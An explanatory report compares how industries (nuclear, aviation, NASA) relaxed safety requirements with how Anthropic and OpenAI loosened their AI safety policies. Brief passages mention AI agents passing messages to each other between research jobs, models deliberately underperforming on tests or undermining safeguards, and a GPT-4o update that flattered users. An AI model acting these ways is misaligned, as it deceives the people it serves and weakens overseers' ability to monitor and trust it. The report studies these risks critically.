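The researchers also compared accidents in the trial year with those of the year before, but the trial was too small to settle whether dropping the rules was safe. If each store normally had two injuries a year serious enough to keep somebody off work, a comparison of ten stores with ten others would miss a halving of the injury rate slightly more than half the time. The stores in each group also came mostly from neighbouring suburbs in and around Brisbane, so the groups may have differed in their staff and customers. Oberg warns that accident figures are only as accurate as the reports they are based on, and a store that has just stopped doing safety paperwork may report fewer minor injuries even though the law still requires it to report them.

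The trial is most useful as evidence that shop staff can manage everyday hazards without a monthly pack of checklists from head office. It provides little evidence about rare disasters, and it left legal requirements such as fire evacuation in place. Eight years later, Lim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested the consequences of removing supposed clutter. No study described here firmly links removing such clutter to a rise or fall in accident rates.

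### The Nimrod safety case

An air crash provides stronger evidence that a completed safety document can do harm. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led an independent review for the government, concluded in 2009 that escaping fuel had probably touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct.

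BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. By then the aircraft had been in service for more than 30 years. For much of that time, fuel near the duct had posed exactly the kind of danger a safety case was supposed to find.

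Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. They used the safety case to document this rather than to look for anything new. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ approved the work without having read the company's reports.

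The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but it rated a fuel leak there as improbable. The RAF's own board of inquiry pointed out that the fleet had been having about 40 fuel leaks a year. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, but the ministry already had maintenance records that gave reason to question the rating.

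Without a safety case, an engineer worried about leaks on the Nimrod could at least have said that nobody had examined the risk. Once the document existed, managers could answer that specialists had assessed the risk and an independent company had agreed. Three organisations shared the work, which made it easier for each to suppose that another had looked properly. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance the facts do not justify.

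Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people produced them. He recommended shorter documents, written as far as possible by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of trying to prove that a system was safe.

### Could AI safety cases go the same way?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that they could. The three work at the University of York, and they compare the published research on AI safety cases with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision. (They also note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.)

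Their main complaint is that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release. A developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but their argument for safety relies heavily on decisions engineers made throughout the design. For an AI model, similar decisions might include changing the training data to limit what the model knows about weapons, or rejecting a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

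Feakins and colleagues also criticise the logic of some published examples. In one, researchers cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the evidence established it. That explanation is needed because a model that fails a hacking test might succeed with better tools or more attempts. The York researchers also want developers to keep a log of hazards and make a named person responsible for accepting each remaining risk.

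These are good criticisms of method, but they don't show that following established practice would make AI safer. The Nimrod's safety case came from one of the organisations with the most experience of that practice. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the whole approach and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case has bad effects on what people believe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But Greenblatt's worry fits the Nimrod well, because people who set out to show that the aircraft was safe overlooked a fire risk that its maintenance records pointed to.

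OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 answer part of the York criticism because they deal with training instead of release, but they may have made another part more pressing. Feakins and colleagues object to writing separate safety cases for separate stages of a model's development, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The separate safety cases that OpenAI now requires for agents' research jobs could miss dangers that arise between jobs, such as the messages that agents passed to each other in July. Researchers who have to attach a safety case to every job will also be tempted to copy the last approved one, and an approver with a long queue may not notice what has changed.

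## What happened when other industries relaxed their safety requirements?

In September 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, let them cut their most expensive leak test from three times every ten years to once. In late 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a different inspection by about seven weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. In both cases companies wanted relief from a costly requirement and the NRC agreed, but it knew far more about the danger in the first case.

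### Leak tests at nuclear plants

A power reactor stands inside a containment, a strong, nearly airtight building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. From 1973, a federal rule called Appendix J required plants to test the containment for leaks. In local tests, staff check individual seals, hatches and valves. In the overall test, they close the whole building, pump in air to the highest pressure they would expect in an accident, and record the pressure, temperature and humidity for up to a day. They use these readings to calculate the mass of air inside, and work out the leak rate from how steadily that mass falls over time. The usual limit is 0.1% of the air per day for one of the two common reactor types and 1% for the other.

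Preparing for the overall test and clearing up afterwards take several days. The reactor has to be off, and nobody can work inside the building during the test. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (Dey, Skoblar and colleagues), the technical study behind the 1995 change, put the cost at $1.89 million per test. About $1.5 million of that paid for replacement electricity while the plant was shut down.

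The NRC had started looking for requirements of this kind in 1984. According to the Federal Register (1995), the NRC recognised that it might have misjudged the importance of some rules when it adopted them and that others might have become less important since. The industry suggested 45 candidates and NRC staff suggested 54, and Appendix J was on both lists. The NRC proposed a revision in 1986, withdrew it in favour of a broader one, held a public workshop in 1993 and issued the final rule in 1995, 11 years after the search began.

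Dey and colleagues first examined about 180 reports of overall tests, covering 110 reactors and roughly 770 years of operation. They found only five cases, about 3%, in which the overall test revealed a failure that local testing could not and did not detect. All five leaks were only slightly over the limit.

The overall test sometimes found big leaks. At the Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois in 1990, staff measured a leak of 24.5% a day against a pass mark of 1.2%, and traced it to a valve. But in almost all cases where an overall test found a local leak, the plant had not run its local tests first. At another plant, the overall test caught a leak that staff had missed because they did a local test badly. The overall test therefore had some value as a check on the local tests, which a count of unique discoveries would understate.

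A sample of 180 tests also can't rule out a rare, serious problem. If none of the 180 found a large leak that only the overall test could reveal, the true rate could be as high as about one in 60 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). With ten years between tests, such a leak would go undetected for about five years on average, compared with about 20 months under the old schedule.

The case for the change therefore depended on how much harm a leak could do. In the accidents that contribute most to the public's risk, the containment breaks open or radioactive material bypasses it, so a small leak elsewhere makes little difference. Dey and colleagues calculated that the permitted leak rate could rise ten- to a hundredfold without significantly changing the public's expected radiation dose. They called the added risk from running the overall test only once every ten years "imperceptible".

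They also considered testing most valves less often. For the Surry plant in Virginia, they assumed that the containment currently exceeded its leak limit 15% of the time and that fewer valve tests would triple this to 45%. They multiplied the extra time by the likely dose from such a leak and by the chance of a core melting while the containment stayed intact. By this estimate, the expected dose to everyone living around the plant would rise by 2.2%. If both kinds of test were done less often, accident risk would rise by between 0.2% and 4.7% at the five plants they studied.

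The NRC relaxed some test requirements less than others. Airlocks leaked more often than other seals, and in ten cases in an industry survey, the leak from an airlock alone approached or exceeded the limit for the whole building. Airlocks therefore did not qualify for the longest test intervals allowed for other seals. Plants also had to test certain important valves at least every 30 months. Any plant could keep the old schedule, but only those with good test records could move to the longer one.

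The study also considered replacing the overall test with a system that looks for leaks while the reactor is running. In 1979 one plant was found to have run for about 18 months with two valves locked open, which left a path out of the containment. France, Belgium and Canada had since developed such systems. Dey and colleagues thought one could find a leak within a day to several weeks, but it works at low pressure and can't show how the building would behave in an accident. They concluded that the small reduction in risk didn't justify requiring one.

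Eight years later, NRC staff reported in *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (2003) that every operating plant had adopted at least part of the new rule, that plants had saved money and that workers had received less radiation. The staff judged that safety had not suffered, but acknowledged that their judgment rested on risk models and "very limited failure data". They also expected plants to take longer to notice a damaged containment, although visual inspections would limit the delay.

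Testing less often also produces less evidence about whether the longer interval is safe. By 2007 the industry wanted to extend the interval beyond ten years, and its trade association's guidance, NEI (2007), drew on plants' experience since 1995. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, likewise reported that test data showed no failures approaching the size of a large release. Both organisations represent companies that save money when the interval grows. The results are reassuring, but they provide little evidence about failures that might occur once in several thousand tests.

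### How the NRC decides on later changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) announced the release of a general guide for nuclear plants that want to change the conditions of their licence. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen. The current version of the guide is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as RG 1.174.

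A plant's owner has to show that a change follows five principles:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It remains consistent with *defence in depth*, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.
- It keeps enough safety margin.
- Any added risk is small.
- The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

The guide gives numbers for the fourth principle, using two rates per year of operation for one reactor. The first is how often the reactor's core would suffer damage. The second is how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could take protective action.

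| Added core damage per reactor-year | Added large early releases per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if total core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early releases are below 1 in 100,000 |
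| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Would not normally consider it |

Raising the yearly chance of core damage by one in a million at each of 100 reactors would mean one extra damaged core every 10,000 years on average. That is tiny, but 20 such changes at one plant could add up to an increase the NRC would normally refuse. The guide therefore calls for the NRC and the owner to consider the cumulative effect. It also limits trade-offs when an owner combines several changes, so a plant can't justify more risk from a common malfunction with better protection against a rare earthquake.

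An owner may be able to justify a request that falls outside the boundaries, and the NRC may refuse one that falls within them. The boundaries are only indicative, mainly because the models leave things out. Defence in depth exists partly to guard against failures that nobody has thought of, which no calculation can include. The NRC could have let owners drop anything not strictly needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose a stricter policy because its estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry.

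Some of the guide's most useful advice involves no calculation. Owners should consider why each requirement was introduced, as Trevor Kletz recommended. They should use the same analysis to find requirements that need strengthening. They should also avoid relying too heavily on procedures as *compensating measures*, meaning safeguards that replace the ones removed. The NRC generally prefers equipment for this purpose because people can forget a procedure.

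Owners should make a change slowly when its effects are uncertain or when it applies to many parts of the plant. The worry is *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at the same time for the same reason. If a plant cuts maintenance on all its pumps in the same month, a pump and its backup may wear out together. Monitoring has to detect deterioration early enough for staff to correct it. When something fails, staff should find out whether the cause could affect similar equipment.

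The numerical limits work only for hazards that engineers can model reasonably well. The NRC had decades of data on valves and pumps by 1998. A company without such data could copy the table and fill it with guesses, but the result would look rigorous while providing little information.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

In 1953, American regulators required most aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flying of a suitable airport, at their speed with one engine out. Piston engines failed fairly often, and the rule limited how long an aircraft would have to fly on its remaining engines. Jet engines were much more reliable. Regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964, but for another two decades airlines usually needed aircraft with more than two engines to cross an ocean directly.

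The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gradually relaxed its limit on how far twin-engine aircraft could fly from an airport. It set out conditions for flying up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 minutes away in 1988, under a system that became known as ETOPS. Approval depended on how often engines shut down in flight on a given combination of aircraft and engine. The target was roughly 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. An airline normally also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly the 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly the 180-minute ones.

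The relaxation relied on double engine failures being very rare. If each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops during an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,100. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in roughly 50 million flights, and the real rate would be lower because many first failures happen closer to an airport.

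That sum assumes the two failures are independent, which isn't always true. In 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all its engines near Miami because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. To reduce this risk, the FAA's ETOPS conditions discourage airlines from having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit. Without such a rule, the excellent reliability figures would have been misleading.

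Regulators can also reverse the permission. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, because compressor blades were cracking. If one engine stopped, the other would be more likely to fail, since the crew would have to run it harder for a long time and this could make its blades vibrate until they broke. The FAA therefore acted before an aircraft had lost both engines this way.

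The step-by-step approach loosened over time. The Boeing 777 received approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, based on extensive testing by Boeing and the engine makers rather than years of airline flights. This evidence was weaker in one respect, because tests can miss faults that appear in ordinary use, but it was still about the aircraft and engines that airlines were going to fly.

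### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. If such a tube broke off, cooling water would rush out through the hole. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect these tubes by 31 December or explain why they could wait.

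FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the reactor's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff thought the risk serious enough to draft an order that would have forced the plant to shut down. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February, and FirstEnergy agreed to measures such as running the reactor slightly cooler until then.

Workers found the expected cracks after the shutdown. In March they also found an unexpected cavity about six inches deep, where boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the carbon steel of the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it was not designed to do that.

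The corrosion had been growing for years, so the delay added only a few weeks to the danger. The signs included rust that had repeatedly clogged filters inside the containment. FirstEnergy had several times put off a modification, first proposed in 1990, that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant had run about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before it shut, counting the lid and other faults. That is 600 times the largest increase in risk the agency would normally consider under RG 1.174.

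In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general, who works independently of the agency's managers, reported that the wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision. He also concluded that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, denied that staff had put the company's finances ahead of safety and defended the technical basis for their decision.

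In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC's reasoning. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it had used its guide for licence changes. According to the GAO, staff did not always follow the guide and mostly failed to record how they had applied it. Their risk estimate was too low, but still above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC objected that the report was unbalanced. It also rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns, because it thought its existing guidance was enough.

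The information FirstEnergy supplied was partly to blame. In 2006 the company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections. The misleading information helps explain why the NRC underestimated the danger, but it doesn't address the GAO's criticism of the agency's reasoning. In 2001 the NRC had a good method but applied it loosely, under time pressure, using facts from the company that was asking for the delay.

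### Challenger and the launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each joint relied on a pair of rubber seals called O-rings, and on that cold morning they did not close the gap in time.

NASA had known about damage to these seals for more than four years. After an O-ring burned through in a different joint, near the rocket's nozzle, managers imposed a *launch constraint* in 1985. This formally barred flights until staff fixed the problem or justified an exception. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the constraint for every flight. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that NASA's most senior launch officials didn't know about the constraint, the reason for it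 or the six consecutive waivers before Challenger's.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Mulloy and other NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled their engineers. Several participants later told the commission that the engineers had, in effect, been expected to prove that a launch was unsafe. The inspector general made much the same complaint about Davis-Besse 16 years later.

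In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation, the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight, engineers calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, so they judged the damage acceptable. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each successful flight seemed to support the previous judgement.

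Vaughan argued that most of these people followed NASA's rules, held the required reviews and wrote the required documents. In relaxing its standard, NASA did many calculations of how much damage a seal could survive, but it never established well enough what was causing the damage or when it would get worse.

Temperature was the most important omission. In the discussion before the launch, people compared only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear link to temperature. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that hot gas had affected the seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four colder flights. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far below that of any of these flights. NASA had the data to see this pattern, and someone could have graphed it in an afternoon.

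Vaughan's account doesn't excuse everyone, because at least some people had not come to regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The organisation had no way for such objections to stop a launch.

### What separates these cases

Relaxing a safety requirement in small steps helps only if someone has decided in advance what result would stop the next step. The FAA let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport in stages, and it allowed each longer distance only when measured engine failure rates were low enough. NASA also moved in small steps before the Challenger accident. Each waiver covered one flight, and each new level of seal damage was only a little worse than the last, but NASA kept flying as evidence grew that the seals were unsafe.

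The people who relaxed the leak tests and the 60-minute rule also knew what each requirement was for. The overall leak test was meant to find openings in the containment, so Dey and colleagues could count how many it found that other tests missed. The 60-minute rule limited the time an aircraft depended on its remaining engine, so the FAA could measure how often engines stopped. At Davis-Besse, staff considered only the stated reason for inspecting the lid, which was to find cracks in the tubes. They overlooked that the inspection could also reveal corrosion, which turned out to be its greatest value.

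Monitoring and the ability to restore a requirement also mattered. The FAA could shorten the permitted distance for a particular engine, and did. At NASA, Mulloy formally had the power to refuse a waiver on any flight, but using it would have stopped the whole shuttle programme. The more disruptive it would be to restore a requirement, the less an organisation should count on doing so.

These four cases can't prove much, because they were chosen with their outcomes already known. Many organisations have probably dropped requirements without any analysis and had no accident, and such cases rarely get written about. Relaxing the containment leak tests may also look like a success partly because so few reactors have had an accident serious enough to need the containment. The cases are better evidence of how to decide whether to relax a requirement than of how often a careless decision ends in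 disaster.

### The Department of Energy's cuts

The latest case, involving US nuclear reactors, has no outcome yet. The US Department of Energy oversees the safety of reactors built under its own authority, which don't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up the testing of new designs and aim to have at least three reactors running by 4 July 2026. National Public Radio reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security directives for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies building them before telling the public.

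According to that report, the department cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It dropped the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, reduced requirements for security and record-keeping, and raised the worker dose that triggers an accident investigation. It also stopped requiring a designated engineer to be responsible for each critical safety system. The Flixborough plant had no works engineer when its staff fitted the pipe whose failure caused the fatal explosion.

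The department said that removing unnecessary regulation would encourage innovation without jeopardising safety. Some of the cuts may well be sensible, because many of the planned reactors are small and contain much less radioactive material than a commercial plant, and 750 pages could easily include a lot of duplication. Critics, including former NRC chairman Christopher Hanson and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the secrecy and to the loss of protections built up over decades.

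The department has made many changes at once to reactors with almost no operating history, and a political deadline influenced the timing. It has not published an analysis comparable to the 1995 leak-test study that would let outsiders see the reason for each requirement and the estimated effect of removing it. No outcome data show whether the cuts have made accidents more or less likely, and a few years without accidents at a handful of reactors wouldn't be enough to tell. Near misses, equipment failures and workers' radiation doses would give an earlier indication, but the department has also reduced some of the records and investigations that would reveal them.

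## Which safety requirements have AI developers already dropped or loosened, and why?

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It publishes the old versions with a list of changes, so outsiders can compare its past promises with its current ones. OpenAI published a full revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Both companies gave reasons for what they removed, and some are good. Several developers have also loosened their practice without changing their written policies, by testing faster or publishing late.

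### Anthropic's first rewrite

Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models comprehensively for dangerous abilities whenever their *effective compute* had grown fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method that get more out of it. Anthropic also had to test after three months of smaller improvements. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter deadline had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

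Anthropic also reported four lapses from its first year under the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

- It finished its latest tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as asking a model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
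- It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety buffer in the policy.

Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have discovered them, so the company deserves some credit for admitting them. But it dealt with three of the four by rewriting the policy, and mainly changed its practice only for the missing techniques. Being three days late is a weak reason to allow three more months, but the missing techniques are a better one, because a hurried test can make a model look safer than it is.

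The buffer mattered more than the deadline, because Anthropic was supposed to design its tests to trigger a warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. Staff tested at every fourfold increase, so a model that passed one test could not reach the dangerous level before the next, provided the estimate was right. Version 2.0 replaced the number with informal forecasts of how further training would affect the results. Anthropic explained that nobody knew how to calculate such a buffer with confidence. If so, the old guarantee was partly unfounded, but the early warning now depends on its staff's judgement.

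Version 2.0 was stricter in one way, because it required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, which its board was to approve. The change probably made the requirement more effective, since a fixed test can miss a new danger.

### Two changes shortly before Claude Opus 4

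Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. It originally promised to define the tests for the next level before it built models at the current one. In March 2025 it dropped this promise because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

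On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of people its ASL-3 security standard had to protect model weights against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a government, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but its timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to fit the security it had built.

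Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, gives a more innocent explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some colleagues thought ASL-3 covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it never had. He thinks covering them was an unrealistic goal in the time available. Anthropic called the amendment minor, but it meant the ASL-3 standard no longer required the company to defend against a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights.

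### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise. Anthropic now sets out recommendations for the whole industry at each capability threshold and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

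Anthropic also dropped its higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. It had never defined them in detail, but Karnofsky says people generally expected them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. That degree of security is now a recommendation to the industry. The ASL-3 safeguards already in place remain.

The third requirement dropped was the *affirmative case*, in which Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. This applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the affirmative case.

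Anthropic dropped the requirement just as it was about to apply. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so Anthropic didn't improvise it in response to Opus 4.6. The company had also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. These reports include much of the information that an affirmative case would have contained.

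Risk Reports remove the burden of proof that the affirmative case placed on Anthropic. The affirmative case had to show that the company had reduced the risk, whereas a Risk Report describes the risk, however large, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Karnofsky sees this as an improvement because authors can be more honest when a bad conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company. But a developer could publish an excellent Risk Report and still release a model that is too dangerous.

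### Anthropic's reasons and replacements

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. One was that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

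Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act when models reached dangerous levels, but they had moved slowly. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the strongest security level it proposed was currently impossible to reach. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

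Anthropic replaced the old commitments with Risk Reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with target dates. It says that the goals aren't binding, but that it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it missed them.

Anthropic has also retained a narrower promise to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Under a second promise, if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them and delay until it does. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation has arisen.

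Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in its first five months, and some of the changes made the policy stricter.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly form |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust order outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
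| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for analyses between Risk Reports | Changed when requirements apply |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; gave fewer staff the unredacted reports; let reports describe a position up to 30 days old; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

The research threshold took several attempts to define. It now concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year because companies use three times as much computing and improve their methods threefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). Doubling the speed at which researchers work may produce much less growth than that.

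In July, Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. It reasoned that the steady progress might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The change also made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic's models were getting closer to it.

### OpenAI removes persuasion

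OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered four kinds of danger: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models' ability to act autonomously. A model that still rated High in any of them after safeguards could not be released. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

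By then, OpenAI had adopted its five conditions for deciding which harms to prepare for in advance. Persuasion probably failed the last one, that the harm be sudden or impossible to remedy, because propaganda usually takes time to work and other people can answer it. But after the change, a model could no longer fail the framework's test for release because it was too persuasive. The remaining measures depend heavily on the model following its rules or on OpenAI catching people who misuse it.

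Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI might well have missed that problem under the old rule too, since testing how well a model argues for a political position doesn't reveal whether it agrees too readily with everyone. Still, the episode shows that a model can influence people in harmful ways that neither approach was designed to detect.

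In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. The European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI had chosen to remove persuasion, a closely related risk, from its main framework 13 months earlier.

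OpenAI also changed its testing requirements. It moved nuclear and radiological dangers, long-range autonomy and self-replication into "research categories", for which it is still developing tests and explanations of how harm could occur. It added models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine safeguards to the same list, and both dangers matter more now than they seemed to then. Results in these categories don't trigger the safeguards required at High or Critical. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its own policy in version 3.0.

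In its first framework, OpenAI said it would run tests at least every time effective compute doubled. By 2025 it could improve a model substantially without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that it could run more often, with occasional deeper investigations by experts. This mainly changes the method of testing, provided that the automated tests find what the experts would have found. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also stopped promising to test specially fine-tuned versions of models whose weights it keeps private. OpenAI hadn't listed this among its changes. Testers fine-tune a model to find out what a determined misuser might get from it, so without this step a model could look less capable than it is.

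### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival is less careful. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase it. It must also disclose the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's safety policy has had an escape clause from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the blog of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 it could also loosen them if another company had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, although it promised to press the American government to act. Both versions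 started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower because of what other developers did. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

These clauses address a real problem, because a careful company that stops may lose its customers and researchers to a careless one. They also create a risk of common-cause failure, since one reckless release could give several developers grounds to loosen their safeguards at the same time, when people most need some of them to keep theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer behind such a release guarantees little protection if that developer has almost no safeguards.

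Anthropic also included a clause that could tighten its safeguards. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

### Shorter tests and late system cards

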